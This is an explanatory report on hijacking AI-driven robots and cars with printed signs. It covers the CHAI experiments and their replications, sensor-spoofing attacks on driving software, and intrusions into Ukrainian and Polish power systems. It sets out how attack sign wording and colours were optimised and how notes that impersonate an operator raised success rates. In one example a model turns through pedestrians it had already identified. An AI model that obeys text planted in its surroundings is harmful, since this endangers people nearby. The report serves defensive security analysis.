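Here p is the developer's prompt, such as a question about what the vehicle should do next, I is the camera image, and y is the reply. The model converts the prompt and the image into the same kind of internal numbers and processes them together, so it can interpret a handwritten detour notice that no engineer anticipated. But nothing in the image shows who wrote the notice or whether that person has authority over the car.

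Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing instructions in the material a language model reads. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker alters the task instruction. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the task unchanged and puts a false instruction where the robot will observe it, for example on a notice stuck to a wall.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, traces the fault to a step after perception, when the system treats a description of its surroundings as a command. The camera and text recognition can work perfectly. Adversarial stickers, by contrast, make the model misread what is there.

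### The CHAI experiments

*CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), tested printed commands on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. The team presented it at an IEEE security conference in 2026. The models had three tasks. In DriveLM, a research driving system, the model answers questions about six street photographs and then picks an action such as braking or turning. In the landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one. In CloudTrack, a drone looks for a particular police car, and the model confirms whether the drone has found it.

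This is a black-box attack, though the attacker knows the task and the prompt and can query the model. The team wanted one sign that would work in many pictures, so they searched for the design π that maximises

Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = y*]

The function g adds a sign with the wording and colours π to picture Iᵢ, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A second language model proposed short phrases and revised them based on earlier failures. A search program then tried combinations of phrases and colours, focusing on the most successful ones.

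The paper's introduction gives attack success rates of up to 81.8% for driving, 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for tracking, figures that UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) repeats. The paper's results tables differ slightly, with 72.8% for landing on GPT-4o and about 92% for tracking on both models. All these rates are for models, with signs that the team had added to the images digitally. The next table covers pictures that the search had not used, and shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer:

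| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Object tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never gave that answer without a sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better text recognition, which suggests that making models better at reading text could also make them more vulnerable to these signs.

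Wording mattered more than appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task, GPT-4o obeyed well-chosen phrases 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% of the time in optimised colours. It obeyed poor phrases in optimised colours only 6.3% of the time. The team can't fully explain why colour has such an effect. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not understand the instructions a car is following.

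### Seeing the pedestrians and turning anyway

In one DriveLM example, GPT-4o initially chose to brake because people were crossing the road. When the team added a sign telling it to turn left, it chose to turn left through the pedestrians. It still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals in its other answers. It justified the turn as following the signal and the road markings.

The model found the pedestrians but made its mistake when weighing them against the sign, so a more sensitive pedestrian detector would not have corrected it.

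A model's stated reasons may not show what influenced its driving. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning and also produce a path for the car. They scrambled words and added spelling errors in the models' typed input but left the images unchanged. This disturbed the car's path in up to 72% of closed-loop simulation runs, but changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. Comparing the same scene with and without a sign is therefore stronger evidence of the sign's influence than an explanation that mentions it.

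Burbano and colleagues tested a small robotic car in a corridor blocked by a second robot, with and without a printed sign on or near the second robot. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the robot, and 92.5% with it nearby. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one reply, GPT-4o warned of a possible collision but then interpreted the sign to mean that moving forward was safe.

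The paper describes scoring these trials on photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so the percentages measure commands, not collisions. But they show that the words still work when printed and photographed with a real camera, even in poor light.

The closed-loop evidence comes from a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof rather than the one strewn with debris. When the debris-strewn roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Every run repeated the same flight path, so the result is weak evidence about other places or approaches.

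### Replications and counter-results

Other teams found the same weakness in 2026, though at very different rates. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in tests of ten models in simulated environments. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report much lower averages of 27.0% on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. They photographed paper notes in a robot arm's workspace and asked the models to plan how to sort fruit into baskets. The arm did not carry out the plans.

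Those averages cover 20 notes the team wrote by hand, without CHAI's search for the best wording. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes attributed to the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. A friendly greeting never produced an attacker's result, so the content of a note mattered, not just its presence.

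Samarakoon and colleagues think Qwen's rate was low mostly because the model overlooked the notes, not because it judged them untrustworthy, so a more conspicuous note might work better.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) object in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that CHAI mainly tests how a model answers questions about a picture. In image-editing and household tasks, they instead gave models an explicit instruction that conflicted with text in the scene. Several of the seven models mostly ignored the text. GPT-5 could read it well but seldom used it in its plans.

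Ignoring all text would protect a car from misleading signs, but it could also make the car miss real warnings. Two edited street pictures illustrate both risks, though each is a single example. In one, a model with orders to drive ahead turned right because of a billboard. In the other, it drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. Chang and colleagues also repeated CHAI's landing attack on a Qwen model, which chose the roof with people on it.

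GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist such attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest on digital prompt injection in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still got Claude Opus 4.5 to misbehave in 13 of 37 scenarios. A low rate per attempt offers limited protection if an attacker can test hundreds of phrases in private and print only the one that works. The contest involved no cameras or vehicles, so its results don't establish a success rate for signs on a road.

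### Language models in the cars of 2026

General-purpose models can already control a real car, at least slowly. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes an experiment in which three researchers connected such models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it around cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches.

Carmakers are adopting a related design, the vision-language-action model, which produces a driving path or control commands as well as words. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (January 2026) named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car due to use Nvidia's Alpamayo model. The car was to offer Level 2 assistance, which requires a driver to supervise. Nvidia's chief executive described the model as operating the steering, brakes and accelerator.

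Nvidia also offers Alpamayo as a "teacher" from which carmakers can develop their own systems. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, the newer version passes proposed manoeuvres and paths to downstream planners, and developers can compress it into smaller models for use in cars. A compressed model might lose some of the teacher's ability to follow arbitrary text, and tests on the large model can't show whether it does.

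Vision-language-action systems entered production cars in China in 2025 and 2026, according to 巨潮WAVE's *物理AI重塑智驾* ("Physical AI reshapes intelligent driving", 2026). In a press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), the supplier DeepRoute.ai says that its 40-billion-parameter model carries out driving actions in real time and that more than 250,000 production vehicles have its driving systems. The release does not say that this model runs in those vehicles.

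These announcements indicate that some models influence motion directly, but not whether other systems can override them. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) cites an unnamed source at a self-driving company, who said in February that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. The source did not describe the checks in particular cars.

### Would a collision check overrule the model?

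Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. In Mobileye's design, one component proposes a path, a second judges whether it is safe, and a third supplies an alternative. The company also collects data from many cars, so its system could give less weight to a new sign that other drivers had ignored. This defence is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and Mobileye cited no test against CHAI.

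A separate check should work best when obeying the sign would make the car hit something. If radar or lidar detects a pedestrian in the planned path, the car can brake regardless of what the model wrote about the sign. Burbano and colleagues describe no such check between the model and their robot car's motors, so we can't tell from their results how a car with one would behave.

Other false instructions would be harder to catch. A collision check might allow a wrong-way turn into an empty one-way street, though a map could reveal the error. It might also allow a needless stop, even one that leaves the car in a dangerous place. A check that uses the same model may repeat the original mistake. When Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model to review its own plan in a separate call, the attack success rate fell to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini, a large improvement, though the check still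 relied on the model that made the plan.

### Deciding which words count

Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all text in the image before passing it to the model. This defense may suit a robot that sorts fruit, but a car has to read road signs. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini and 6.7% on GPT-4o, but has the same drawback. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication is also difficult on a public road, because a car may need to obey a road worker it has never encountered.

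*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* therefore recommends setting limits on which actions a sign can trigger in a robot and whether it can alter a safety rule. For example, an unfamiliar sign could make a car slow down but never cancel its braking for a pedestrian. An attacker could still use such signs to hold up traffic. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, advises against letting a language model control motors and brakes directly.

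Chang and colleagues tried to separate helpful signs from misleading ones. One model call lists the text in the scene, a second classifies it as a legitimate warning or not, and a third plans the action. Across their image-editing and household tasks, misleading text succeeded in about 2.5% of cases on average with this method, and most models followed more than 95% of helpful text. DeepSeek's model followed only 38% of the helpful text in one set of tests. The three calls also take time. If each took half a second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel 20 metres before it had a plan.

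## When does a sensor error become a crash?

A false sensor reading causes a crash only if the software between the sensor and the brakes doesn't correct it, and the car is too close to the real obstacle to avoid it by the time it detects it. In one study, stickers that fooled a stop-sign detector up to 71% of the time never made a simulated car run the sign. In another, a simulated car's camera and lidar both failed to detect a specially shaped traffic cone, and the car hit it in all 100 runs.

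### How far an error travels

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues draw each attack as a path through a graph. Each node is an error, such as a missed pedestrian, and each link has a condition that must hold for one error to cause the next. For a lidar removal attack, the path runs from missing points to a missed object, then a wrong plan, then a collision. One link requires that lidar dominate the sensor fusion, so the path ends there if the fusion can still recover the object from camera data.

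Whether a sensor error leads to a crash depends largely on four properties. Precision is how closely the error matches the one the attacker wanted. Continuity is how well it lasts from frame to frame. Intensity is its size, such as the number of metres by which a position is wrong. Closeness is how near a false or missing object is to the car's path, and the object usually matters only if it is near enough to require an immediate response.

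Nearby objects are often harder for an attacker to fake or hide because they return more lidar points and fill more of the camera image.

The graph contains no probabilities. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how it handles uncertainty. Identifying a path also does not show that an attack would work. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) identified 103 ways for a false signal to affect a vehicle's actions, of which earlier studies had carried out 26.

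### Tracking, prediction and control

A tracker gives each new measurement only partial weight. In its simplest form, it calculates

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

where K is between 0 and 1. Suppose K is 0.2 and an attack shifts the measured position of a parked car by 2 metres. One false frame moves the estimate by 0.4 metres, and the next correct frames pull it back. Ten false frames in a row, about a second of data from a typical lidar, move it by 1.8 metres.

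Trackers also keep an object for a while after the detector loses it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much this protects a car from stickers on stop signs. They filmed printed signs on a real road from 4 to 45 metres away and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and ordinary controllers driving at 25 to 35 mph.

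The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of 5% to 71% when tested on the detector alone, but none caused a violation in ten runs at each speed. The 71% figure overstates that attack's effect, because beyond 20 metres the detector missed the unaltered sign too. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One detector still found the stickered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to brake.

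The team then redesigned the stickers to work best at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. With one redesigned sign, the car failed to stop in every trial at 35 mph but in none at 25 mph. The slower car could wait to brake until it was closer to the sign, and at 10 to 15 metres the stickers hid the sign in only about 4% of frames. The simulator dropped detections at random, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, which could make a tracker lose the sign sooner.

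Tracking and prediction can also enlarge an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a ghost vehicle at medium range, too far away for its position alone to trigger an emergency stop. If the false position shifts from frame to frame, the tracker calculates a speed, and the prediction module uses that speed to project the ghost's future position. Suppose the ghost appears 33 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, drifting towards the car's path at 2 metres per second. It is predicted to reach the path in two seconds, just as a car travelling at 60 km/h would arrive there, so the planner brakes hard.

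The false positions have to be precise and continuous for this to work, and real driving software may discard them anyway. Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Zhang and colleagues doubt that one published attack would work on Apollo, because it relies on a false prediction about a parked car.

In one small experiment on recorded driving data, switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, and the replacement track was too short for a prediction. In another, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position led to a false prediction that another car would accelerate towards it. Neither experiment included a vehicle that could react.

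Control software is the last stage that can block a sensor error before it reaches the steering and brakes. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patterns on three open-source driving programs in CARLA, a driving simulator. Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three. Patterns designed to steer it out of its lane all failed at first, although they changed the direction the neural network chose.

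Two of the programs compare that direction with the GPS route and replace it if the difference is too large. When the team switched off this rule in one program, the car left its lane. The other program still followed the road, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands. The attackers knew the networks' inner workings and had turned off realistic lighting on the patterns, both of which favoured the attack.

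### When fusion cancels the error

Fusion's effect on a single-sensor attack depends on how the software settles a disagreement. Suppose an attack fools the lidar 90% of the time, and the camera, which nobody is attacking, makes the same mistake by chance 5% of the time:

| Fusion rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor reports it | 4.5% | 90.5% |
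| Accept an object only if both sensors report it | 90.5% | 4.5% |

Real fusion software weighs confidence scores and past frames instead of applying such a simple rule, but it faces the same trade-off. Waiting for sensors to agree helps keep the car from braking for objects that aren't there, but the car may then miss a pedestrian.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested fusion against false lidar points. When they placed the points without regard to the camera image, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion programs. It did much better when the false points lay in the same direction as a real vehicle, because a single camera can't measure distance directly. The width of an object in the image is

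s = fL/D

where f is the camera's focal length, L the object's real width and D its distance. An object 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres looks exactly as wide as one of 0.9 metres at 15 metres. False points in line with a real car therefore don't contradict the picture, even though they put the car at the wrong distance.

All eight perception programs in the study, five of which combined camera and lidar, were significantly vulnerable to this version, which could create a false object or hide or move a real one. But the study assumed that an attacker could add up to 200 points to the lidar's data at chosen distances. Newer lidars with randomised timing would scatter those points.

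Fusion can also fail when one sensor temporarily counts for more than the others. A common way to combine two position estimates a and b is to weight each by its certainty:

fused position = (a/σₐ² + b/σ_b²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

Here σ is the expected error of each estimate. Suppose lidar correctly places the car at 0 metres from the lane centre, with an expected error of 0.1 metres, and a false GPS signal places it at 2 metres, with an expected error of 1 metre. The fused position is wrong by 2 centimetres. If the lidar's expected error rises to 1 metre, as it might on an open road with few landmarks, the fused position is wrong by 1 metre.

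According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the attack in *Drift with Devil* (2020) used moments when production-grade positioning software let GPS override more reliable sensors, and the resulting errors were large enough to take a car off the road.

Sensor data can also cause errors when it arrives late. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data in a recorded scene by one second, a program that combines camera and lidar data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both sets of data were genuine, but they no longer described the same moment.

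Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 detection and localisation attacks in Zhang and colleagues' survey under sensor fusion. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that 16 proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Success rates for single-sensor attacks probably overstate the danger to a car with several sensors, but nobody knows by how much. The newer *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests five fusion programs against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, though on recorded data and with only one sensor under attack at a time.

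### One object that escapes both sensors

The usual argument for sensor fusion assumes that at least one sensor is still correct. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption with a single object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. An object's shape affects both its camera image and its lidar points, so they searched by computer for small changes in shape that made both detectors miss it. Random dents of similar size worked in only 8% of scenes.

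Researchers digitally added altered objects to 100 recorded street scenes. Both detectors missed the altered traffic cone in every scene and an altered toy car in at least 91% of them. The objects were designed with full knowledge of the detectors (a white-box attack), but those designed for one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited. The team drove a real vehicle around a printed 75-centimetre cube, and the lidar detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, with a cone at less than a sixth of its real size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while they found a normal cone at 19. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021)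 says that neither camera nor lidar recognised the object in the vehicle test, but the paper reports only lidar results for that test.

The researchers put a digital model of the altered cone in a simulator and had Apollo drive towards it at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one in all 100. Apollo did not detect the altered cone with either sensor in any frame, so the tracker had no earlier detection to carry forward and fusion had no conflicting detections to reconcile.

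The system in this test combined only camera and lidar. Cao and colleagues suggest that radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, could make the attack harder, although a change in shape can affect radar too. The best defence they tried, which smooths the sensor data, still left the attack with a 66% success rate. By May 2021 they had informed 31 companies, and 19 said they were investigating.

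### Stopping distance

A late detection can be as harmful as none. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 8.3 metres before it brakes and another 19.8 metres while braking. It therefore needs about 28 metres.

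If the car first detects the obstacle at a shorter distance D, it hits it at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

as long as braking has started by then. The result changes steeply over a few metres:

| First detected at | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits at 57 km/h |
| 15 m | Hits at 49 km/h |
| 20 m | Hits at 38.5 km/h |
| 25 m | Hits at 24 km/h |
| 30 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 40 m | Stops 12 m short |

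Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar until the car is 20 metres away, as in the road tests at this speed. A car that relies on lidar hits the pedestrian at 38.5 km/h. If a camera or radar detects the pedestrian at 40 metres and the software acts on the detection, the car stops with 12 metres to spare. If the detection comes at 25 metres, the car still hits the pedestrian, but at 24 km/h and with about 40% of the energy, because impact energy depends on the square of the speed.

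The other sensor helps less if the fusion software waits for confirmation. Suppose the camera detects the pedestrian at 30 metres but the software spends another half second checking the lidar. The car then hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h instead of stopping. Braking gently during the check would lower the impact speed.

### Collisions, needless stops and lane departures

Researchers have demonstrated some harms on real vehicles that were driving themselves, but only at low speeds:

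| Harm | Closed-loop test on a real vehicle | Closed-loop test in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A small development vehicle hit a mock car at up to 5 km/h | Apollo hit the altered cone in 100 of 100 runs at 30 km/h |
| Needless braking | A test car braked at 8 km/h for a vehicle that mirrors had created | False shared data caused braking on 9 of 12 clear roads |
| Leaving the lane | None in the studies described here | One driving program left its lane after researchers disabled its GPS rule |
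| Stopping and blocking the road | The development vehicle stopped at a false wall and stayed there | Printed patterns stopped all three driving programs |

The figure of 9 roads out of 12 comes from *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a study of cars that share what their sensors detect. False data made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane, and the victim lost 11.7 km/h on average, or 52% of its speed, within a second. This deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is less than half that of the hard braking in the example above. The danger depends mostly on the car behind. If its driver brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars, measured in seconds, must be at least the driver's reaction time to avoid a collision.

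In the same study, another attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim car's lane. This delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst of these the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. Hiding a real object is generally more dangerous than faking one, because the car may hit the hidden object without slowing down.

Evidence from complete vehicles is weakest for lane departure. *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* summarises an attack in which a patch on the road misled a production lane-centring system. The attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, in less than a second, which is too fast for many drivers to take over. The summary also gives a collision rate of 100%, but does not specify whether those collisions involved a real car.

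A simulator's overall score can hide the difference between these harms. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, uses a common CARLA benchmark that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that hits one and completes its route gets the same score as a car that stops halfway and harms nobody.

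*AD²* also explains that much of the evidence is simulated because testing a real vehicle in the same range of situations would be expensive and demanding. *MetAdv* (2025) offers a compromise with a test platform that passes commands from a simulation to a physical vehicle.

A stopped car is usually the least violent outcome, although it can block traffic or an ambulance. A car can also stop by mistake without an attack. In May 2021, according to UC Irvine, a Waymo taxi failed to handle ordinary traffic cones, stopped in the road and needed roadside assistance.

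## How have intruders turned software access into failures of power equipment?

Intruders have blacked out parts of Ukraine by opening circuit breakers and stopped a steam turbine in Poland by halting the controllers that ran it. Publicly known attacks on power grids have ruined a lot of control electronics, but the best-known case of commands wrecking a generator is a US government test. The equipment in these attacks ran on conventional software, which either carried out the intruders' commands or stopped working, so no AI controller was deceived.

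### Loss of view, loss of control and damage

Operators suffer a loss of view when they can no longer see what a plant is doing, and a loss of control when they can no longer command it or when someone else can. Damage means that a machine such as a turbine or transformer needs repair before it can run again. An intruder with control can black out a district without damaging equipment by opening a breaker, and the power comes back when someone closes it.

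A plant can usually keep running through a loss of view, because the controllers beside its turbines still work when the connection to a distant control room fails. The danger grows with time, because the operators may miss a developing problem and be unable to change the plant's output.

Protective relays can prevent damage to power equipment even when an intruder has taken control of it. A relay acts on its own readings, so it can disconnect an overloaded line whatever the control room has ordered. Customers may lose power, but the equipment survives. But a relay won't stop an intruder from opening the breaker of a healthy line, because that looks like ordinary switching. Modern relays are also small computers, and an intruder who disables one removes the protection.

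Utilities can limit how long a loss of control lasts by sending staff to a substation to switch off the remote controls and work the breakers by hand. This takes people who know the substation, and many small substations have no one on site.

### The Aurora test and the Ukrainian outages

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that commands alone could damage a generator. A generator connected to a grid turns in step with it. If its breaker closes when the two are out of step, the grid forces the heavy rotor back into line, and the shock can break the machine. In the Aurora test, the engineers misused a digital protective relay to repeatedly connect a large diesel generator to the grid out of step, and it shook, smoked and failed. They had full access to the machine, so the test did not show that an outsider could easily cause such damage.

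In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 230,000 customers lost power for several hours. The intruders also disabled communications equipment, so the companies couldn't close the breakers from their control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies lost some electronics, but their lines and transformers still worked.

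A year later, an attack on a transmission substation cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The intruders used Industroyer, a program that can send commands directly to substation equipment. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also tried to disable relays so that the lines would lack protection when crews restored the power. That part of the attack failed, and Slowik inferred its purpose.

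The Slovak security company ESET attributes both outages to Sandworm, which analysts commonly link to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped Sandworm from using a new version of Industroyer against an energy company. The group caused an outage that October, the security company Mandiant reported a year later. The intruders used a substation's control software to open breakers while Russian missiles were hitting power facilities across Ukraine. Mandiant did not say how many people lost power, and the missile strikes make it hard to isolate the effect of the intrusion.

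### Poland, 29 December 2025

Three years later, in snow and freezing weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, covers the farms and the larger plant. Investigating the smaller plant took more than three months, and CERT Polska published the findings that August in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

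| Target | What the intruders did | Effect on operators | Effect on production | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communications equipment | Grid operators lost view and remote control | None | None |
| Plant that heats almost 500,000 customers' premises | Tried to erase data on its computers | No reported loss of view or control | None | None |
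| Plant that heats 50,000 residents' homes | Stopped and locked controllers | Plant staff lost control of some equipment | Steam turbine and water treatment stopped | None |

At the wind and solar farms, the intruders attacked the substations that connect each site to the regional grid. They damaged the controllers that send the site's readings to the distribution operator and pass its commands back. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept feeding power into the grid. The operator could at least tell that the readings had stopped, whereas false readings would have misled it about the state of the sites.

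CERT Polska says the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk as well. But according to its analysis, even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The destruction was at least partly automatic, and rather crude. When it failed against one device, it did not go on to the next ones on that part of the network.

In two cases, the intruders disabled protective relays, which shut down and would not restart. A substation can run normally without a working relay until a fault occurs. The relay then fails to disconnect the faulty equipment, although backup protection may still do so. The investigators reported no fault, so the missing protection had no visible effect that day.

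Dragos, which helped respond to the attack, wrote that the intruders had disabled key equipment beyond repair, according to The Hacker News (2026). The devices CERT Polska lists as damaged are controllers, relays, computers and communications equipment, not turbines.

At the larger heat and power plant, suspicious activity began in March 2025, nine months before the attack. Investigators couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On 29 December, the intruders started a wiper, a program that destroys data, on more than 100 computers. The antivirus software did not detect it. Another security program detected changes to decoy files it had planted and stopped the wiper. A modified version failed later that day. The intruders also tried to erase servers directly and overwrote parts of the disks on at least one.

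The effect a successful wiper would have had on the heating is uncertain. ESET, whose security software blocked the wiper, found no function in it for controlling industrial equipment, though the intruders may have had other tools. Erasing the operators' computers would most directly have stopped the operators from monitoring the plant. The plant might then have run on its local controllers for a while, or the staff might have shut it down as a precaution.

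Officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. A senior Polish minister said the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack as UK and EU impose*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska's similar figure is for customers who get heat from the larger plant. Losing heat was probably the greater worry in that weather, because a national grid can often replace one plant's electricity from elsewhere, while a district heating network may have no other source.

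### The plant that stopped

The intruders came closest to causing a serious physical effect at the smaller plant. At about 7 a.m., they stopped several of its PLCs and, according to the staff, locked them with a password so that nobody could restart them. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use shut down, and the combined production of heat and electricity stopped.

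Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers and reloading the control programs from backups. The intruders remained in the network until about 10:10, so they could still interfere with the repairs. The interruption was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response and reports no damage to the turbine.

The company did not suspect an attack at first. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so it assumed they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated further because it already knew about the other attacks. If this plant had been the only target, the stoppage might have been recorded as an ordinary error, as some earlier attacks elsewhere may have been.

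Resetting the controllers during the recovery also erased their logs, which the manufacturer confirmed it couldn't retrieve. The intruders had disabled the device they had entered through. Investigators had to work backwards from records elsewhere in the network, which is one reason the case took months.

### Missing separation and weak passwords

The farms' firewalls accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password, and many devices behind them still had the passwords set at the factory or during installation. CERT Polska found that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password can give access to many sites. The intruders erased the firewalls' records, so investigators couldn't establish exactly how the intruders first got in.

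Hitachi Energy, which made some of the damaged controllers, said its controllers were also running outdated software without the recommended security features, according to The Hacker News. The company has an interest in stressing its customers' mistakes. CERT Polska partly supports its account, because some of the controllers could check whether new software was genuine, but nobody had switched that check on. However, the check had a flaw that might have let an intruder bypass it.

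Some operator computers at the farms had a different administrator password from the rest. The intruders tried to break into these computers but failed, and left them undamaged. They also failed to log in to the firewall of the smaller heat and power plant. These are only a few cases, and the computers may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that an ordinary precaution, a strong password, stopped a group that could attack dozens of sites at once.

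Poor separation between networks let the intruders reach the smaller plant from a wind farm. Both sites were connected to a private mobile data network that the distribution operator used to communicate with field equipment. The network was separate from the internet, but a misconfiguration let any device on it contact any other, and a device at the plant still had its default password. The plant's security therefore depended on a wind farm owned by someone else and a network managed by others.

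CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used this kind of private network. It found in surveys that the same configuration was common in Poland, and believes the configuration is widespread abroad. It now advises plants to trust these networks no more than the internet.

Polish distribution operators typically require farms to send them data over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network. But nobody had set similar rules for the administrative settings of the mobile routers that carried the data.

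Small producers are likely to remain attractive targets. Dragos points out that they run many sites on tight budgets and need remote access because staff are rarely there. Their sites often share a standard design, so an attack that works at one may work at others.

### The dispute over who did it

Investigators agree that the attackers had links to Russia but disagree about which group they belonged to. In January 2026, ESET attributed the wiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos named Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with moderate confidence. CERT Polska instead pointed to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service.

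ESET based its judgement largely on software and methods. The wiper skips certain folders and treats small and large files differently, much like another wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. The intruders also spread it through the victim's network as Sandworm often does. ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. But it acknowledged that Sandworm had usually worked covertly in Poland, either spying or disguising destructive attacks as extortion.

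CERT Polska attributed the attack to Static Tundra mainly because the characteristics of the servers and routers behind it largely matched those that Cisco and the FBI had described for the group. It judged the similarities between the wipers too general to identify an author, but couldn't rule out that Sandworm had taken part. Nobody had publicly linked Static Tundra to a destructive attack before, which counts against CERT Polska's conclusion.

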